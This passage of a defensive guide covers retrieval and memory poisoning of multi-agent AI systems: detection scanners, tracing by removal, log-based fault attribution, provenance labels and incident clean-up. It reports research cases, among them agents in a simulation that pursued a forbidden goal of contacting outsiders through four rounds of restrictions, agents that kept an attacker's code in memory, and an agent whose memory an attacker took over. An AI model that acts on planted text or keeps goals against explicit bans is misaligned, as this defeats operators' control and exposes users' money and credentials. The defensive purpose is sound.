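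Genuine pages can also score high. Although the eight genuine documents came up for at most one query each, a page on approval limits may come up in nearly every invoice review. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) tested a scanner on larger collections, running up to 10,000 queries to look for items that come up far more often than the typical item, especially across unrelated subjects. In each of two image collections of about 5,000 items, the scanner ranked nine of the ten planted items among the ten most suspicious and all ten among the top 20.

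However, the scanner found none of the ten planted items when they targeted a single subject and the collection also contained 15 harmless items that came up for queries of all kinds. The harmless items filled the top of the list. When Habler and colleagues limited the queries to the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten.

They also scanned a million clean web passages to see how often the scanner would raise false alarms. Every passage scored below 10, so an alarm set at 10 would have produced no false alarms in this collection. Planted items in the other tests scored between 13 and 17, but the researchers had calculated those items' vectors directly to attract as many queries as possible. An attacker who has to write a plausible policy page might not achieve such high scores, and Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with low retrieval rates may escape detection.

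The invoice company could use retrieval counts to decide which pages its clerks should read. The clerks would check the most widely retrieved pages once, and after that only new arrivals and pages whose range of queries has suddenly grown. The company should make a separate list for each subject, so that general policies don't crowd out a page that dominates searches on bank details.

### Tracing by removal

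Once the company has found a harmful result, it can remove a suspected page and rerun the task to see whether the harm stops. Ahad and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Run the failed task three times with the full store. If fewer than two runs reproduce the harm, stop.
2. Sort the documents by how often searches retrieve them.
3. Remove the first document and run the task three more times. If the harm is absent from at least two runs, name that document as the cause.
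4. Otherwise, put the document back and try the next one.

Tests of the procedure covered 25 cases of poisoning and 14 harmless cases. In one poisoning case the harm didn't recur, so there was nothing to trace. The procedure found the false document in 21 of the other 24 and raised no false alarms in the harmless cases. A tool that looks for suspicious content in the documents found none of the false documents.

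All three misses involved gpt-oss-20b and health records. The model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers removed the false document, apparently because earlier outputs in its memory contained enough clinical vocabulary to sustain the behavior.

The results are also less certain than they look. They come from the sixth round of the experiment, and the researchers had changed the procedure and one of the test documents between rounds. Two earlier rounds each had one false alarm. Even without those rounds, zero false alarms in 14 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 19%.

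The store in these experiments held 90 genuine documents and one false one. Testing each of the 91 takes up to 3 + 91 × 3, or 276, runs. If there is only one cause, halving is much faster. The company removes half the documents and reruns the task. If the harm stops, the cause is in the half it removed. Otherwise, it is in the other half. The company then restores all the documents and repeats the test, this time removing half of the suspect half. Seven rounds narrow 91 documents to one, which takes 3 + 7 × 3, or 24, runs.

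Sorting the list can make the first method competitive. If the false document is fifth on the list, the company finds it after 18 runs. The log can also shorten the list, because three agents that each retrieved three passages read at most nine different documents. Testing those one by one takes no more than 30 runs.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Three runs per document are not always enough. Suppose a false page causes harm in 90% of runs. While it is still in the store, there is a 2.8% chance that at least two of three runs will be harmless anyway, and the company would then blame whichever innocent page it had just removed. If it tests 45 innocent pages before reaching the false one, it has a 72% chance of blaming one of them. Halving takes only seven rounds, so the risk of searching the wrong half is at most 18%. With either method, the company should confirm the result by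 running the task perhaps ten times with the suspected page and ten times without it.

Several causes are a more serious problem. Two false pages might each be enough to cause the harm, or they might cause it only together, like the earlier pair of pages on a "simplified procedure". A third way to search is to start from a store known to be clean and add half the suspect pages at a time. The methods then give different results:

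| Causes | Remove one page at a time | Remove half at a time | Add half at a time to a clean store |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false page | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Two pages, either of which is enough | Harm never stops | Often ends at an innocent page | Finds one; repeat to find the other |
| Two pages that work only together | Finds one of them | Finds one of them | Finds nothing if the pages are in different halves |

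When either of two documents can cause the harm alone, removing only one doesn't prevent it. The company could remove documents two at a time, but 91 documents form 4,095 pairs, and testing them all would take more than 12,000 runs.

Prompts and tools are easier to trace because they have fewer versions. If a company has released 40 versions of its base prompt and the harm began with one of them, it can test the middle version and keep halving the remaining range. Six rounds will find the first faulty version, provided that every later version contains the fault too. For a tool, the company can replace a logged result with the correct one and let the agent continue from there. This works even if the operator of a remote tool has changed it since.

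Replays can also mislead because changing one step often changes later prompts, tool results and the way agents coordinate, as Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Broke the System?*. A replay may therefore succeed because the agents happened to take a different route. Repeating the replay helps, as does keeping everything except the suspected input the same.

### Tracing false passages in a large store

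Rerunning a task for every page is impractical in a store with millions of them. Checking only the passages the agents received misses false pages that ranked too low to be returned. Suppose an attacker has added five false pages on the same subject and each search returns three. If the company deletes the three in its log, the next search returns the other two and the harm recurs.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a method that searches further down the list. It sorts all the texts by how well they match the question and divides them into groups the size of a normal search result, for instance five. The model answers the question from one group at a time, in order, until half of the groups tested do not produce the wrong answer. With groups of five, if the first group produces the wrong answer and the second doesn't, the search stops and ten texts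 remain as suspects.

RAGOrigin then scores each suspect text on how closely its vector matches the question's, how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and how well the model can predict the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the texts into two groups. The higher-scoring group contains the suspected false texts. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 15 attacks and seven sets of questions, including one with a store of 16.7 million texts, and report that it outperformed the existing methods.

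Splitting the suspect texts into two groups always labels one group as false, even if the model made the mistake by itself. A company should therefore first use a control copy to check that the wrong answer depends on the retrieval store.

Cui and Liu go further and try to find the false words within a passage. Their method, RAGCharacter, starts from the log of a failed task, hides parts of the passages the model received, and reruns the model to check whether the wrong answer depends on the hidden words. In tests with five kinds of poisoning and six models, it achieved the best overall balance between finding the false text and not selecting too much around it. This would let a clerk correct a single sentence about bank details and keep the rest of the page.

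Removing a sentence from the logged passages shows whether it contributed to this error. Deleting a page from the store also shows whether the error will return, because the next search may bring up another false page in its place.

### Methods that only read the log

Rerunning a task costs money, and some tasks can't be repeated, so a company may have only the log to work from. Log-based methods are meant to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, which Xia and colleagues define as the earliest step at which correcting a single action would have prevented the failure.

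The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent tasks. Its creators' best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time, according to Ahad and colleagues. They were much worse at naming the step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compare published results with rules that don't read the log at all:

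| Way of naming the step | 126 computer-generated cases | 58 hand-crafted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from the original benchmark | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| Always the first step | 15.9% | – |
| Always the last step | – | 12.1% |
| Always the same step number, chosen to suit the cases | 26.0% (second step) | 13.4% (ninth step) |
| RAFFLES, a later method | 51.6% | 27.6% |

In the computer-generated cases, the original methods did no better than always naming the second step, and in the hand-crafted cases they did worse than always naming the last step. RAFFLES did clearly better than either rule, so logs do contain useful evidence, but it still missed the faulty step in about half of the computer-generated cases and nearly three quarters of the hand-crafted ones.

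Naagarajan and Streif also built their own benchmark, with customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. On three of its sets of cases, always naming the last step as the decisive one gave the right answer 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. This is because most of these agents had given up, and the benchmark labels the point where an agent gives up as the decisive step. A high score on such cases therefore doesn't show that a method can identify what went wrong.

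To find failures with a real turning point, researchers replayed each task and checked after every step whether the right actions could still produce the correct result. In the larger of their two collections, only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which this became impossible. They then used 38 such failures from the other collection to test the simple rules of picking the first, middle or last step. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess, which did this well because the tasks were short.

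Often no single step causes a failure. In another collection of 143 real agent logs, Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% contained more than one labelled error, with an average of four.

Automatic monitors also often misjudge which tasks failed. Naagarajan and Streif used a language model to classify 660 logs, and it labeled 97% of them failures, including all 64 successes. A monitor that combined the agent's internal activity, its text and its tool errors did better, catching about 63% of failures but also flagging 10% of successful tasks. If 1% of the company's 500 daily invoices went wrong, this monitor would raise about 53 alarms a day, only about three of them for actual failures. It could help clerks decide which tasks to check first, but it couldn't replace their checks.

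Xia and colleagues try to improve on a single reading of the log. One model picks an agent and a step, and several others review its choice and vote, with votes weighted by each reviewer's reported confidence. The reviewers aren't independent, because they all read the same log and see the first model's guess. Xia and colleagues found that the vote was not accurate enough to use as the final answer, so they instead used the reviews to train the first model further.

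Looking for one responsible agent also works poorly when the agents' errors share a cause. Correcting any one of the three invoice reviewers would have stopped the payment to the thief. The first approval therefore counts as the decisive step, and the blame falls on the reviewer who gave it, although all three followed the same false page. If two approvals were enough, correcting one reviewer would not stop the payment, so no step would be decisive.

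Xia and colleagues report that methods for tracing poisoned text work poorly on ordinary multi-agent failures, which often build up from small mistakes and leave no single false text to find. Before choosing a method, the company should therefore rerun the failed task, replacing each shared input in turn with a control copy. If the harm disappears with a clean policy store, the company should search the original store for the page responsible. If the harm remains after each replacement, the log may help the company find an agent's mistake.

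## Separating agents, containing a fault and cleaning up after it

Once the invoice company has traced the wrong payments to a false page, it has to remove the page and everything the agents produced from it. The size of that job depends on how much the agents shared.

### What sharing is good for

Agents that know different things make conflicting decisions. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a lead agent that splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One misreads its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game, and the lead agent has to combine the two. Sending the original task to both subagents would prevent some misreadings, but they could still choose clashing visual styles because neither sees the other's work.

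Yan, who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, argues that every action an agent takes contains unstated decisions, so each agent should see the full record of what the others have done. The simplest way to do this is to have one agent do the whole task. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams of developers who built separate agents for planning, execution and review, which lost context at every handoff and used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

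Separation can also stop agents from helping each other. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store, the agents could no longer finish a calculation split between them.

A shared document can also make agents safer. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams of Claude models behaved less safely than a single Claude model, apparently in part because responsibility was spread across the team. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did giving the whole team a safety specification. The study covers only Claude models. A mistake in the specification would reach every agent on the team, so it needs the same review as a base system prompt.

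### What reviewers should not share

Ten months after the first post, Cognition was running several agents on one task, but usually let only one write code while the others advised. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that a separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. To Cognition's surprise, review worked best when the coding agent and the review agent shared no context beforehand.

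Yan gives two reasons. Models make worse decisions as their context grows, and a coding agent that has worked for hours has a very long context. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions can also question bad ones, such as a request for an insecure design. The post gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Starting a reviewer with a fresh context also doesn't give it different sources. Cognition's two agents read the same code, and a false line in the project's documentation could mislead both. The invoice company should therefore give its reviewers the same payment rules but keep their notes and conclusions separate until each has decided. It should also give them different sources for any fact that, if wrong, could lead the company to pay a thief.

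### Splitting a source

Suppose the policy store has a 2% chance of being poisoned in any year, and a poisoned store misleads every agent that reads it. With all twenty agents on one store, the expected number of misled agents is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4. If the company moves ten of them to a second, independent store with the same risk, the expected number is still 0.4 (2 × 10 × 0.02). The chance that at least one store is poisoned rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, but the chance that all twenty agents are misled falls from 2% to 0.02², or 0.04%.

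So the split leaves the average number of misled agents unchanged and makes an incident almost twice as likely. But a poisoned page now makes the agents disagree, which shows the company that something is wrong. This works only if the agents reviewing each invoice use both stores. If each store served its own half of the invoices, all three reviewers of an invoice would still read the same page and agree.

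The voting rule matters as well. With two stores and three reviewers, one store has to serve two of the reviewers:

| Stores behind the three reviewers | At least one store poisoned | All three reviewers misled | Majority misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two (serving two reviewers and one) | 3.96% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Three | 5.88% | 0.0008% | 0.12% |

Adding a second store cuts the invoice company's risk to a fiftieth because the company pays only if all three reviewers approve. It would not help a company that pays on a majority vote, because the two reviewers who share a store can outvote the third.

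These figures depend on the stores being independent. Suppose half of each store's 2% risk comes from a master document that both copy. The chance that both are poisoned in the same year is then about 1%, some 25 times the figure for independent stores. A shared upload form or a careless clerk who edits both stores would have a similar effect. An attacker who knows about the second store can also poison both. To look for hidden copying, the company can make a harmless change in one store and check whether it appears in the other.

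Two stores can also hold different information without a fault. If a clerk updates the approval limit in one store a day before the other, and the change affects 5% of invoices, 25 of that day's 500 invoices may get conflicting reviews. It therefore makes sense to duplicate only a few facts, such as bank details and approval limits, and keep a single copy of the travel policy.

### Different models and different sources

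Using a different model for each reviewer is less work than maintaining a second source, but it protects against a different fault. Suppose two reviewers check an invoice. Each source has a 1% chance of being wrong about it, and each model has a 1% chance of misreading what it is given. The chance that both reviewers fail depends on what they share:

| The two reviewers have | Both fail, if different models err independently | Both fail, if different models share half their misreadings |
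|---|---|---|
| The same model and source | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| Different models, the same source | 1.01% | 1.50% |
| The same model, different sources | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Different models and sources | 0.04% | 0.52% |

Changing only the models or only the sources leaves the 1% risk from the other. Changing both helps much less if the models tend to misread the same things.

Different models often make the same mistakes. The 60% agreement on wrong answers that Gradient Institute cites comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared 349 models on one collection of test results, 71 on another and 20 on scoring CVs. By comparison, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

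Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong, which is unsurprising because one is built on a close relative of the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so on 99.87% of theirs, although neither company has publicly stated any direct relationship between the two models. Buying from two suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee two different models. A company can check by giving both models questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.

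Some of the agreement behind the 60% figure may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 of its models had got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. The paper traces agreement of this kind to flaws in the test, so the models may have been right and the answer key wrong.

The figure also applies to questions with several wrong answers. When reviewers can only approve or hold an invoice, two who are both wrong always agree. For the invoice company, the more useful number is how often a second model errs on the invoices the first gets wrong.

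Gradient Institute also recommends checks that use a different method altogether, such as human review or fixed rules. The company's payment software could block payments to any supplier whose bank account changed in the last 30 days unless a clerk has logged a phone call to that supplier. This rule uses neither a language model nor the policy store, so a false page can't change it.

### Labels that stay with the text

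Separate stores don't stay separate if agents copy text between them. When a reviewer agent reads a supplier's upload and saves a note in shared memory, it moves the supplier's claim into a place that other agents trust. To prevent this, the software can attach a provenance label to each text that records its source and how far agents may rely on it. Agents could then take a delivery date from text labelled "supplier" but couldn't use that text to change a payment rule.

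FIDES, which lost its labels between sessions, works well within one. According to Ahad and colleagues, it stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests. Their alternative writes the label into the store's metadata when an agent saves the text, so every later search returns the label with the passage. This took two changes to the code and blocked 107 of 110 attacks. Ahad and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence, so an attacker who sets out to defeat the labels may do better. Still, labels did much better than judging documents by their content. A-MemGuard, which has several validators vote on whether a text looks hostile, missed half of the false policies and blocked 80% of genuine compliance documents.

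Even persistent labels can fail when an agent summarises a page, because the software may record the agent as the summary's author. One fix is to give every output the label of the least trusted text in the agent's context. If ℓ(x) is the trust level of text x, and the context contains the texts x₁ to xₙ, then

$$\ell(\text{output}) = \min_i \ell(x_i)$$

The rule has to cover the whole context because nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced the model. If 5% of passages are untrusted and each note draws on ten passages, the rule will label about 40% of the notes untrusted (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If agents then write new notes from ten of these notes each, more than 99% of the new ones will be labelled untrusted, and the label will no longer help tell notes apart.

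The company can slow this down by having agents save links to the original pages instead of summaries, or by letting a clerk check an important note and raise its trust level. Neither measure helps if a finance clerk puts a wrong limit in the policy store, because the label will correctly record a trusted author.

If labels contain source document identifiers as well as a trust level, the company can also use them after an incident to look up every record that came from a false page.

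### Eight towns that kept the attacker's text

A large experiment shows what can happen when agents spot an attack but nobody cleans up after it. The New York startup Emergence AI built eight simulated towns, each with ten agents, for a project called Emergence World 2 (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). All the towns started in the same state, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). Seven each ran on a single model, and the eighth had a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them vote, run code and transfer money.

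Starting on the fourth day, the researchers sent three waves of phishing messages. The first two linked to a web page that promised free credit and supplied code to run. The third included the code in the message. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* adds that the town running on Grok had died out by then, so seven towns faced the attack. Agents in all seven recognised it and warned the others.

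Some agents opened the link or ran the code anyway. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes, filing part of it as "valuable technical documentation". None of the towns removed the traces afterwards. About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town tried to open the attacker's link again. The researchers had already taken the page offline, so the attempt did no harm.

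According to Qubit, the agent found the link in an old message, whereas Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* says the agents had remembered the address. A clean-up has to cover both old messages and the agents' memory. Techno-Science adds that someone checking straight after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

Publishing a correction didn't stop agents from treating a false claim as true either. On the tenth day, every town received a forged memo from its town hall saying that human lawmakers planned to shut down advanced AI, including the simulation. Agents in the DeepSeek town found within 2 hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed, and published a refutation. Over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries. The agent that had published the refutation made 56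 of them.

Each model had only one town, so differences between the models could easily be chance. The researchers also designed the towns to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in a business. Emergence concludes that the software around an agent should prevent it from running outside code or saving a stranger's text, regardless of the agent's own assessment of the danger. The startup sells services built on this idea, though Qubit notes that the experiment's data are public.

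### The response, step by step

Yang and colleagues name recovery as one of two key challenges in defending multi-agent systems. The other is path closure, which means checking that a defence really blocks an attack's route through the system. They also note that the way a system stores its data determines whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair what agents derived from it. A company therefore has to prepare most of the following steps before an incident:

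1. Freeze the faulty input.
2. Stop consequential actions.
3. Restore a known good version.
4. Find and remove derived records.
5. Revoke and replace credentials.
6. Rerun the affected tasks.
7. Verify that the fault is gone.

Freezing a page removes it from search results and prevents edits, but the company keeps a copy. Deleting it at once would destroy evidence about who added it and make it harder to recognise text that agents copied from it. If the company knows only that something in the store is wrong, it should freeze the whole store and hold the invoices that depend on it.

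The freeze affects only new searches. Agents in the middle of a review still have the page in their contexts, and approved payments may be waiting in a queue. The company should therefore stop payments at about the same time, preferably with a single switch in the payment software.

Telling the agents to stop may not be enough. In the Claude town, the agents decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation, and four real people replied. According to the Russian report, the agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt, and gave it up only after the researchers closed off the means of contact. They had chosen the goal themselves rather than taken it from a poisoned page, but an organisation shouldn't count on a new instruction to override something agents have already planned and discussed.

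### Choosing the version to restore

The most recent backup may already contain the fault. In a two-week study, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and let twenty researchers try to help or mislead them. During one attack, an agent's name changed from Ash to "Amber". Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos* shows three saved versions of Ash's memory file, one from a week before the attack and two from during it, ten minutes apart. In the latest version, the agent is still called Amber and the attacker still controls the memory, so restoring it would have restored the attacker's control.

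The company should therefore work out when the fault entered and restore the last version from before that time. If the false page is twelve days old, this also undoes twelve days of genuine edits. A clerk can go through the version history and check each edit before putting it back. A correct change to the approval limit from last week should be among the first, or the outdated limit will cause new errors.

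### Finding the derived records

A derived record is a note, file, payment decision or other output that an agent produced from the faulty input and that remains after the task ends. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested sixteen email and calendar-invitation attacks on agents with no active defence. The agents stored the hostile text in 98% of tests on average. Activation, in which a harmless later request triggered the stored text, averaged 60%. After an incident, the company should assume that any agent that read the false page saved something from it.

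The logs make it possible to follow these records from one task to the next. Let D₀ contain only the false page. Each round adds every record written by a task that had something from the previous set in its context:

$$D_{n+1} = D_n \cup \{\text{records written by tasks that read anything in } D_n\}$$

The search ends when a round adds nothing new. Suppose the false page appears in 30 invoice reviews, and the reviewers saved six supplier notes after reading it. Those notes appear in 45 other reviews, where reviewers saved three more notes. The three notes appear in another ten reviews, where reviewers saved none. The company then has nine notes to delete and 85 reviews to check. If it searched only for the page, it would find 30 of the 85 reviews and leave all nine notes in memory.

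Some of the notes may be harmless, because an agent can read a false page without using it. Checking each one would take longer than deleting it, and agents can usually write a useful note again. Payments need more care, so a clerk should check each one before reversing it.

If the logs are incomplete, the company can restore the whole memory to its state before the fault. Suppose the fourteen agents that share supplier notes together write 60 a day. Going back twelve days would delete 720 notes to remove nine bad ones. This is wasteful but safe, provided the old version is clean and the company also deletes any copies kept elsewhere. *When Agents Remember Too Much* used the same approach between attacks, resetting each agent to a clean copy of five days' memories.

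Searching only the obvious places can miss a record. In the 200 simulated workspaces of *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker's goal appeared only in the agent's memory file, so a search of the user's profile would have missed it. The 46-hour case suggests searching old messages too. Copies may also exist in caches, exported reports and emails to suppliers, and the company has to contact the people who received the reports or emails.

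### Credentials, reruns and the final check

Unlike a wrong approval limit, a planted command might be used to steal passwords. In the Gemini town, internal data ended up on an outside server. If hostile text reached agents with access to secrets, the company should treat every credential those agents could read as stolen. It should cancel those credentials immediately if an attacker may be using them, even if this means doing step 5 early.

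The company should issue new credentials only after the agents' memories are clean. An agent that still has an instruction to send out its passwords could send out the new ones too. The company must also close the account or upload form through which the false page arrived, or the attacker can add it again. If several agents share an account, cancelling it stops all of them, including those that never read the page.

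The company then has to rerun the 85 affected reviews with fresh contexts and the restored store. Payments that haven't yet left the bank come first, because the company can still stop them. The reruns should produce decisions without carrying them out, or a supplier could be paid twice. A clerk compares the old and new decisions and deals with those that differ. If money has already gone to a thief, the company has to contact the bank to try to recover it.

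The company can verify the clean-up by repeating the search for derived records and sending the agents an invented invoice with changed bank details. It should also inspect the stored files, because an agent can appear to have recovered while its memory still contains the attacker's text. Ash, for example, returned to its old name in a separate recovery session, but Bau Lab's record shows no rewrite of the memory file during that session.

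A single check soon after the clean-up proves little, because agents may not read a surviving note for weeks. Suppose they read a supplier's note at random times, once every T days on average. The chance that nobody has read it after t days is

$$e^{-t/T}$$

If a supplier's note comes up about once a month, there is a 94% chance that no agent will have read it after two days. That chance takes about 90 days to fall to 5%. The company can test sooner by sending an invented invoice for each supplier named in the deleted notes, which should make the agents retrieve any remaining copy.
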